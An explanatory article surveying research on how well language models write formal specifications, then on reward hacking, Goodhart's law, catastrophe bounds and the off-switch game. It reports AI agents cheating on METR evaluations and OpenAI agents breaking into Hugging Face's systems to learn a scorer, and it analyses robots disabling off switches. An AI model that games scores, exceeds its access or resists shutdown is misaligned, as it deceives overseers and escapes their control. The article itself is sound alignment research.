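Language models can now write both programs and specifications, so researchers have begun to measure how often the specifications are right. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, each with a description in English and a human-checked specification. In the paper, a generated specification is sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts every correct program. Unsound specifications are the dangerous ones, because an incorrect program can satisfy them.

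Each specification was checked first by trying to prove that it was sound and complete. If that failed, it was tested on examples, typically five correct results and 12 incorrect inputs or results per task. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications judged sound and complete for 52.3 per cent of the tasks, though some may have been wrong in ways the tests did not reveal.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. A model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written one that it could not see. It then had to write a program and prove that the program met the human-written specification. No approach completed both tasks for more than one problem. A model could also fail by not finding a proof, so the low score doesn't mean that nearly all the specifications were wrong.

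A later audit found that many of the human-written specifications were wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to agents built on three newer models and investigated every disagreement with the reference specifications. They concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them all. These errors occurred even though the problems were short and self-contained and, according to Thakur and colleagues, the annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work.

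Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contained errors in the formal notation. In 15 of them, the annotators had written "P and Q" where they meant "if P then Q". If P means that the input is valid, the mistaken version requires every input to be valid, which no program can ensure. This kind of error makes the stated requirement too strict, which wastes effort but does not allow a bad program to pass. In another 21 cases, the annotators had misread the English description.

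Errors are dangerous when they make a specification too weak. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications, and they succeeded more often when the flaw had weakened the specification. Some of those programs may do what the English description asks, but the proofs do not show that they do. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, while comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of them.

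Newer models seem to write much better specifications than those of 2025 did. With the results of two or three runs combined, the agents produced a valid specification for 98.8 per cent of the problems with Claude Opus 4.6, 93.2 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 87.0 per cent with Kimi K2.5. In a single run with the simplest instructions, the figures were 91.3, 84.5 and 75.2 per cent. However, the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's output and found its judgements reliable, but an inspection is weaker evidence than a proof.

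No agent proved equivalence with the reference for more than 67 of the 161 problems. Most of the gap came from the flawed references, but none of the strongest agent's specifications matched the reference on 13 problems where the reference was sound. The English descriptions of these problems had more than one reasonable reading, and the readings most often differed over which inputs the program had to handle. Neither specification of such a problem can be called correct until somebody decides what the description was supposed to mean.

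A proof of equivalence can be misleading. In two cases, the strongest agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference specification only because no program could satisfy either one.

### Specifications that accept a wrong program

A specification should catch incorrect programs, so it can be tested directly on programs known to be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 incorrect human-written solutions to programming contests. They gave a language model each solution and its English requirement, without mentioning the error, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against that specification. Since every program was wrong, verification should have failed whenever the specification was faithful.

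| Model | Usable specifications (of 903) | Classed as faithful | Accepted the wrong program | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 33 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 83 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 69 | 116 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. This probably understates what the models can do, because they ran with extended reasoning turned off and many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify. If all 303 of these were faithful, GPT-5.5's share would rise from 26 to about 60 per cent. The classification relied on up to 40 test cases per specification and agreed only moderately with human judgement.

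The column for accepted programs is more relevant to safety because it counts the incorrect programs that received a proof. For GPT-5.5, the researchers classed six of the 33 specifications as too weak to reveal the error and 27 as cases where the program had misled the model. In those 27, the model had read the correct requirement but wrote a specification that described the program's mistaken behaviour.

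GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 3.7 per cent of the wrong programs and, in a separate test, only 25.2 per cent of 500 correct ones. If equal numbers of correct and wrong programs were submitted, about 13 per cent of those accepted would be wrong. The share would be higher if wrong programs were more common.

The prover's weakness also partly explains the low acceptance rate. Among programs with nested loops, the verifier accepted none of the wrong ones and only five of the 172 correct ones. Among programs without branches or loops, which are much easier to verify, it accepted 31 of 48 correct programs and nine of 72 wrong ones. A better prover might therefore accept more wrong programs as well as more correct ones.

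Passing verification can also be a reason to distrust a specification, because the specification may merely copy the program. One contest problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a ring at each stage. Given the requirement and a correct program, GPT-5.5 defined the figure stage by stage, and the verifier could not prove that this definition matched the program's formula. When GPT-5.5 received only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and verification succeeded at once. Over the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 183 times when it saw only the program and 126 times when it also saw the requirement. Developers who keep whichever specification passes will therefore tend to keep copies of the program's logic, including any errors in it.

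*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports an older result in which language models wrote conditions for the outputs of Java functions. These conditions caught one in eight bugs in a standard collection of real ones, including some that an established automatic tool had missed. Code containing the other bugs would still have met the conditions.

### Checking a specification against the request

Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this weak specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models can spot mismatches between a request and its specification. The collection includes 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract for a small program,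 and the verifier reports success on all of them. The creators of the original examples chose them for this property, so 182 out of 182 does not measure how often verification misses errors.

Amster and colleagues first showed a model the requirement and the formal statement together and asked whether the two agreed. The average of its accuracy on matching pairs and its accuracy on mismatched pairs ranged from 79.6 to 84.0 per cent across four formal languages. A model that has just read a request to sort a list may misread the specification as describing sorting when it doesn't. So they had one model translate the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the two English texts. With added guidance about which differences matter, this raised the average to between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent.

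On the small programs, the improved method caught 94.5 per cent of the 182 mismatches, but it also rejected about 8 per cent of the contracts that did match. The benefit depended on which model made the comparison, and it almost disappeared in a variant where the strongest model tested also saw the formal statement. A more important limitation is that the method compares a specification with a written request. If the designers of a self-driving car asked only for protection of pedestrians, a specification that leaves out cyclists would match the request.

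### Agents that find another way to score

A learned agent may find behaviour that none of its designers considered. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI wanted an agent to race in a boat-racing game, but trained it to maximise its score. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets whenever they reappeared, and it never finished the race.

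Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets the stated requirement but not the intended one, and reward hacking when it does so by exploiting the signal used to train it. Syed and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation and from misreading an instruction. They illustrate it with an agent that marks a task as complete without solving it, but do not measure how often this happens.

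Cheating by recent models has become common enough to interfere with measurements of their abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated this time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

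The way evaluators score cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if evaluators exclude the three cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. These estimates can be very far apart if the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer.

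METR's highest estimate is more than 20 times its lowest, so the model must have cheated on enough tasks to affect the estimate. But this ratio does not measure how often the model cheated, because it also depends on how long the affected tasks were and how the evaluators fitted their curve.

### Telling the causes apart

The boat race was clearly a specification failure. The stated objective was the game's score, and the agent scored highly without doing what OpenAI intended. The training had succeeded, and more accurate predictions would have helped the agent collect more points.

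GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. A scoring rule that gives credit for cheating misstates what the evaluator wanted, but this doesn't explain why the model cheats. Its developers may have used training rewards that also gave credit for cheating, which would be a specification failure. Or the rewards may have been correct, but the model learned a habit of seeking high scores that goes wrong on new tasks. It may also have misunderstood which methods the evaluators allowed. The three time horizons are compatible with all of these explanations, and deciding between them would require at least the training rewards and a record of what the model did in training.

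A failure of containment can make such cases harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that scoring influenced what they did, but they should not have been able to reach another company's systems whatever their aim. Better isolation would have blocked the attack even with a bad scoring rule, though a better rule might have removed the reason for it.

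None of these systems works like the agent in the theorem, which calculates the cost of every action and takes the one with the lowest. The boat agent came closest, because people knew exactly what score it was trained to maximise, but it had learned habits that earned points rather than comparing every possible way of driving. A language model may not represent any single cost function. Cheating by such systems is good evidence that a stated objective can reward behaviour nobody wanted, but weaker evidence about what an exact minimiser would do with the same objective.

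Collections of striking failures also can't be used to estimate how often specifications go wrong, because people rarely report a scoring rule that worked. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose a set of specifications before they know which are faulty and then check all of them. The audit of CLEVER did this and found 80 errors in 161, which is the closest figure here to a base rate. But it covers only short programming exercises translated into one formal language, and the rate for robots or software agents could be quite different.

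## How an error in the objective behaves under stronger optimisation

The self-driving car with an old map spared the cyclist only because it didn't know about route C. A stronger agent finds more plans, and any of them may involve a harm that the designers left out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an upgrade lets an agent find 1,000 new plans, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an unlisted hazard that costs less than every safe plan. The chance that at least one of them is such a hazard is

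1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

One such plan is enough, because the agent takes the lowest-cost plan it can find. The chance is about 1 per cent if the upgrade reveals only ten new plans, and above 99.99 per cent if it reveals 10,000. The cost function is equally faulty in all three cases.

The calculation assumes that the plans are hazardous independently of one another, which is often false. If all 1,000 plans use the same bridge and are hazardous only if it is weak, the chance that at least one plan is hazardous is 0.1 per cent. If exactly one plan is hazardous and we don't know which, that chance is 100 per cent. In both cases, each plan on its own has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hazardous. The effect of errors in an objective therefore depends on how they are related as well as how common they are, and the theorems below make very different assumptions about how they are related.

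### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose objective mentions only some of the things people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective is a proxy for what people want, and the robot eventually makes it as large as resources allow. (This paper and the others below use rewards rather than costs.)

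Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under this optimisation, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows what could happen from one starting point if no attribute can fall below zero.

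| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the attributes are equal, the proxy and the total rise together, so the company would have good evidence that its proxy works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls below its starting value.

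The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no upper limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, in many cases where each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The second rules out omissions that can only do limited damage.

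Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy regularly. Each version of the proxy should mention the attributes that give people the most extra value for a given amount of resources. In the example, these are the attributes with the lowest levels. The proxy should therefore start with revenue and engagement, and people should switch the robot off once all four attributes equal 5.

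This remedy works only if the robot lets people change its objective and doesn't change the world too much between updates. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without that assumption, people can guarantee only that they gain nothing, by switching the robot off at once. They also have to know how much they value every attribute at every step, including those they leave out. The remedy therefore suits designers who know what they care about but can't fit it all into one objective, and it would help less if they had never thought of something that matters, such as the safety of cyclists.

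Another remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

### Proxies that never mislead

A designer might accept a crude proxy if increasing the proxy reward never reduced the true reward, which expresses the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that this condition is nearly impossible to meet. The paper calls a proxy and the true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

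Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it may score two sets of rooms equally when the owner prefers one, but it never ranks a set above one that the owner prefers.

This second proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite order.

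Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment where policies may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy. Suppose no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and consider mixtures that follow the best with some probability and otherwise the worst. Under each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. If that mixture differed between the two rewards, a mixture halfway between the two would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. The mixture must therefore be the same under both rewards for every policy, so the two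 rewards rank all policies identically.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help. But for a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts cases where the proxy underrates a good policy that the agent would never find, such as a dishwashing robot's policy for solving climate change. The safety theorem requires much less, because a cost function can rank the safe routes in the wrong order and still meet the separation condition.

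Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also consider the definition too restrictive. They take a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and define hacking as occurring when the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A theorem in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules out hacking in this sense for the reward functions that the paper's method produces. Such a guarantee is only as good as the reference policy, so if the reference policy for a car sometimes hits cyclists, the new policy may too.

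### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains why this happens in Markov decision processes. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its reward rises fastest.

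For example, a maintenance robot might divide a ten-hour shift between repairs, inspections and standing idle. The stated reward is 2 for an hour of repairs and 1 for an hour of inspections, but the owners value an hour of repairs at 1 and an hour of inspections at 2. The robot improves its schedule in whichever way raises the stated reward fastest.

| Hours of repairs, inspections, idling | Stated reward | Value to the owners |
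|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 10 |

The robot first replaces idle hours with repairs, which benefits everyone. When the idle hours run out, it has reached a face of the solid and has to change direction. It can now raise the stated reward only by giving up inspections, which starts to make the owners worse off.

In general, if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees (it is 60 degrees in the example), an agent that starts inside the solid improves both rewards at first. Each time it reaches a new face and turns, the true reward may begin to fall. This becomes more likely as optimisation continues, but is less likely if the angle is small.

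Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxy rewards increasingly strongly in small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their 30,400 cases. They made the proxies by blending pairs of random reward functions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail in this way.

They also give a rule for stopping in time. Designers supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain, for a given amount of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. The maintenance robot gains 2 for each idle hour it replaces with repairs, but only 1 for each inspection hour. The second rate is half the first, and sin 30° is one half, so the robot stops before giving up inspections if θ is above 30 degrees. With a correct limit of 60 degrees, it stops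 when the owners' value is 12. If the designers are overconfident and set θ to 20 degrees, it gives up inspections too, and the owners' value is 10.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the agent has to stop as soon as any reward function within the angle θ might start to fall, even if the true one would keep rising. The maintenance robot would stop at 18 instead of 20 even if the stated reward were exactly right.

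John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in the comments on a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε, by the same reasoning as the earlier bound on the margin. The problem arises when the proxy stops being even roughly right. In his example, the British paid for dead snakes to reduce the number of snakes. Counting dead snakes was a reasonable measure until people responded by farming snakes.

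One of the paper's authors largely agreed. A proxy often looks close to the true reward only on the behaviour people have seen so far, whereas the angle compares the two across all states and actions. Two rewards that agree until snake farms appear may therefore have a large angle between them. This makes the angle the right thing to bound, but also very hard to estimate.

### How much a safe objective has to convey

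For a fixed objective to remain safe however capable the agent becomes, designers must convey enough information about what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much they must convey. The paper considers consequentialist objectives, meaning those that judge only outcomes. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. Designers supply a proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face, and the agent then learns the environment and maximises the proxy perfectly.

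Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The primordial value is the best average true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function chosen with no such information. They expect this value to be much lower, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world completely. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic. If the threshold is just below the contemporary value, even performance slightly worse than that value can count as catastrophic.

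One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to minimise outages and pass simulation tests. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. This would make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. Designers can forbid both tricks once they know about them, but the agent may find others.

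The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Write t for the safety threshold and p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained by that kind of optimisation. If the agent's average performance is at least t, the proxy must carry at least

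(1/p) × [ t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can attain.

In a special case from the paper, every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. We can imagine sorting all outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and picking one at random. The agent can attain only the outcomes in that group, and it takes the one with the highest proxy reward.

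The designers don't know which group the lot will select, so they need a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If the proxy carried no information, the top outcome in each group would be safe one time in 100. Raising this to 90 times in 100 takes at least 5.5 bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designers must convey at least 5,500 bits in total. If they knew in advance which group the agent could attain, 5.5 bits might be enough.

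Policies chosen at random do much better than this in the special case, because Marklund and colleagues stipulate that safe policies are more common than safe outcomes. This assumption reflects their view that the danger comes from competence. An agent that knows nothing tends to do something harmless, while an agent that can attain any outcome in its group will bring about whichever one ranks best under its proxy.

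### Putting numbers into the bound

With a threshold of 0.9 and a baseline term q of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 5.5 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the bound is 5.5 million bits, or 0.69 megabytes, which is about the size of a novel in plain text.

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts. For their coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that designers would need to list perhaps millions or billions of records, because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable. The table shows what the formula requires for different values of q, with a threshold of 0.9.

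| Baseline term q | Bits in the square brackets | Bound if p is one in a million | Bound if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.69 megabytes | 0.69 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 17.5 | 2.2 megabytes | 2.2 gigabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 89 | 11 megabytes | 11 gigabytes |
| A decimal point followed by 2.7 trillion zeros | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

Only the last row matches their description. A record's length doesn't matter by itself. If one record in 100 is safe, about 7 bits are enough to pick out a safe one from an agreed list, even if each record fills a terabyte. The amount in square brackets reaches a terabyte only if safe records are extraordinarily rare. They might be that rare if we count every possible string of characters, since nearly all of those are gibberish. But then the short instruction "no gibberish" would exclude most of the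 unsafe records, and the assumption of independent rewards rules out such an instruction.

A large total more plausibly comes from very low attainability. With q at 0.01, a million terabytes requires p to be about one in 10¹⁸. A value that low isn't extreme for complete records, because no agent could make a year of other people's prompts come out exactly as planned. But it makes the objective hard to specify only if two records that differ by a single comma can differ completely in value.

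The bound is also only a minimum. If it comes to a megabyte, a safe objective must contain at least a megabyte of information about what people want, and it may need far more. A large file of training data may still contain less than a megabyte of this information, because only the part that reveals people's preferences counts.

### Preferences with patterns

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have patterns, and a single rule such as "do not kill anyone" settles the value of a huge number of outcomes. According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods. The theorem does apply however designers produce the objective, but it assumes that people's preferences have no patterns a designer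 could exploit.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, which divides outcomes into known groups of similar ones. Outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this hardly helps the designers, at least in environments without chance events. They assume that if the agent can attain one outcome in a group, it can attain all the others. The group is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound doesn't shrink.

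This assumption seems wrong for the coding agent. The records in which the grid runs for a year without a major blackout contain different user prompts, so nearly all of them are unattainable in any given environment. But a competent agent could usually attain one of them. If it could do so in half of all environments, p would be at least 0.5, and with the earlier values of t and q the bound would be at most 11 bits.

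That figure is too optimistic because some records without a blackout are worse than others. In some, the agent keeps the lights on by cutting off a hospital. The designers would have to divide these records into smaller groups, each harder to attain than the whole. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how finely people's preferences divide the outcomes, which the theorem doesn't determine.

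The theorem also covers only objectives defined by the outcomes of an agent's actions. "Stay switched off" is a very short objective, and by the paper's assumptions an agent that does nothing is fairly safe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the objective concerns the agent's actions rather than their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological and give the example of training a system to imitate human actions. The filters and prohibitions described earlier also restrict actions directly, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

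They have a good reason for concentrating on outcomes. People hope superintelligent systems will do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. A designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one, but can't write down the right actions. They also point out that today's systems usually have fixed parameters when in use and don't explicitly maximise an objective over outcomes. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

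### Optimising less

Even a proxy with very little information can help an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent multiplies the probability of each policy by e^(λ × its proxy reward), then rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. At λ = 0 the proxy has no effect, and as λ grows the agent becomes more likely to choose the policy with the highest proxy reward.

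Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any information limit above zero, there is some proxy within the limit and some λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, and its only extra condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added. A small increase in λ then favours better policies slightly more often than worse ones.

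For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies. 499 have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0, and 500 have a true value of 0.7 and a proxy reward of 1. The last policy is disastrous, with a true value of −1 but a proxy reward of 2.

| λ | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 23% |
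| 10 | −0.96 | 98% |

Of the settings shown, λ = 2 gives the best average, but it makes the disaster 13 times as likely as at the start. So a moderate amount of optimisation can raise the average and reduce safety at the same time. The theorem concerns only the average and doesn't specify which λ designers should use. They couldn't find the right value by watching the proxy, because it keeps rising as λ increases.

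Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, suggest limiting optimisation with quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 10 per cent of its options. If one of 1,000 plans is hazardous and it scores best, a maximiser always picks it, but this quantiliser picks it only one time in 100. Repeated use weakens this protection, because over 100 independent choices of this kind the chance of picking at least one hazardous plan is 63 per cent. If the 100 best-scoring plans are all hazardous, the quantiliser always picks a hazardous one.

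### Objectives that pass strict tests

Cross and colleagues ask whether designers could rule out dangerous objectives by testing them. In their model, researchers accept an agent only if its values are provably close to human values, and the agent then optimises the world with increasing power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if this optimisation eventually drives human value to its lowest possible level.

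In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, human and agent values lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states in which the two differ. One example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
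| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but a strong optimiser still causes the crash. If people value no state at the maximum of 1, a test excludes all catastrophic values only if it allows no errors. With 20 switches, the researchers would have to get more than a million settings exactly right. If people value some states at 1, the test can allow a few errors, because a single wrongly valued state can at most tie with them.

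For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough, however small and rare the errors it allows. For example, an objective could equal the human value function plus a very thin spike at the worst possible state. Random sampling would almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimiser would end up there.

Their last model is a response to the objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that proxies need not leave anything out. The agent wants more of everything that people want more of, but it may trade one thing against another at a different rate than people would. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Some such agents would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, an agent of this kind can push human value down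 to a given level if and only if some efficient state is that bad. A state is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. So an objective can include everything that matters and still lead to a bad result, although that result will be efficient.

These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist among those that pass the test. As Cross and colleagues point out, they don't give the probability that training will produce one. At the junction, suppose exactly one of the agent's four values is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent causes the crash only if the wrong value is the one for the crash and is above 0.9, which has a chance of ¼ × 0.1, or 2.5 per cent. If the error always concerns the crash, because crashes never occur in the training data, the chance is 10 per cent.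 The theorem is the same in both cases, so estimating the probability requires knowledge of how training goes wrong.

### Whether learned objectives generalise well enough

Some researchers expect learned objectives to be good enough in practice. Marklund and colleagues mention *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, as an example of the disagreement about these risks. More recently, Cross and colleagues described their own spiked function as "not particularly natural" and said they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want.

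The argument is that training tends to favour simple functions, and a function that penalises harm to people in every state is simpler than one that makes an exception for a single terrible state. If an objective learned from many human judgements includes a general idea of injury, that idea will probably cover cyclists even if all the examples involved pedestrians. The objective's errors would then be neither independent, as Marklund and colleagues assume, nor concentrated at the worst possible point, as in the proof by Cross and colleagues.

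This is a strong reply to both theorems, but it doesn't show that learned objectives are safe. The simplest function that fits the examples may be the wrong one, as when a network learns to avoid painted lanes instead of cyclists. A capable agent that had learned "nobody complained" instead of "nobody was harmed" could find ways to harm people who can't complain. Cross and colleagues also note that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a general preference for simple functions doesn't by itself yield a probability.

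The evidence partly supports both sides. Karwowski and colleagues describe experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised language models against learned reward models and scored the results with a "gold standard" reward. The gold-standard score rose and then fell as optimisation increased, but it fell more gently with larger reward models and more training data. Better learning therefore made the objective more robust, but not safe to optimise indefinitely. Recent models also still cheat, as described earlier, so greater capability hasn't ended such problems.

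## Agents that treat the objective or the world as uncertain

Designers who can't write down a correct objective or count on training to find one can try to build an agent that stays safe with a faulty objective. Most such agents are uncertain about either what people want or how the world works. Several of these designs have theorems, each of which relies on some other assumption in place of a correct objective.

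### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue its objective while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what that person values.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters in the attic. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants the space, in which case recycling the box is worth 10 to her. Otherwise she wants the letters, and recycling them is worth −10. The robot can recycle the box at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it go ahead or switch it off.

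| Robot's choice | She wants the space (60%) | She wants the letters (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a rational human, meaning one who allows a plan exactly when its value to her is at least zero. Waiting is then never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that treated the switch as a random event would not have this reason to wait.

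If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, however, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that she wants the space, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 1 per cent. In this example, the robot defers only to an owner who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

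When the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × g − |μ| × r.

Here g measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and r is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of an informed veto, and the second is what the robot would lose if the vetoes were random. As σ shrinks, the benefit disappears, and a robot that is certain will defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

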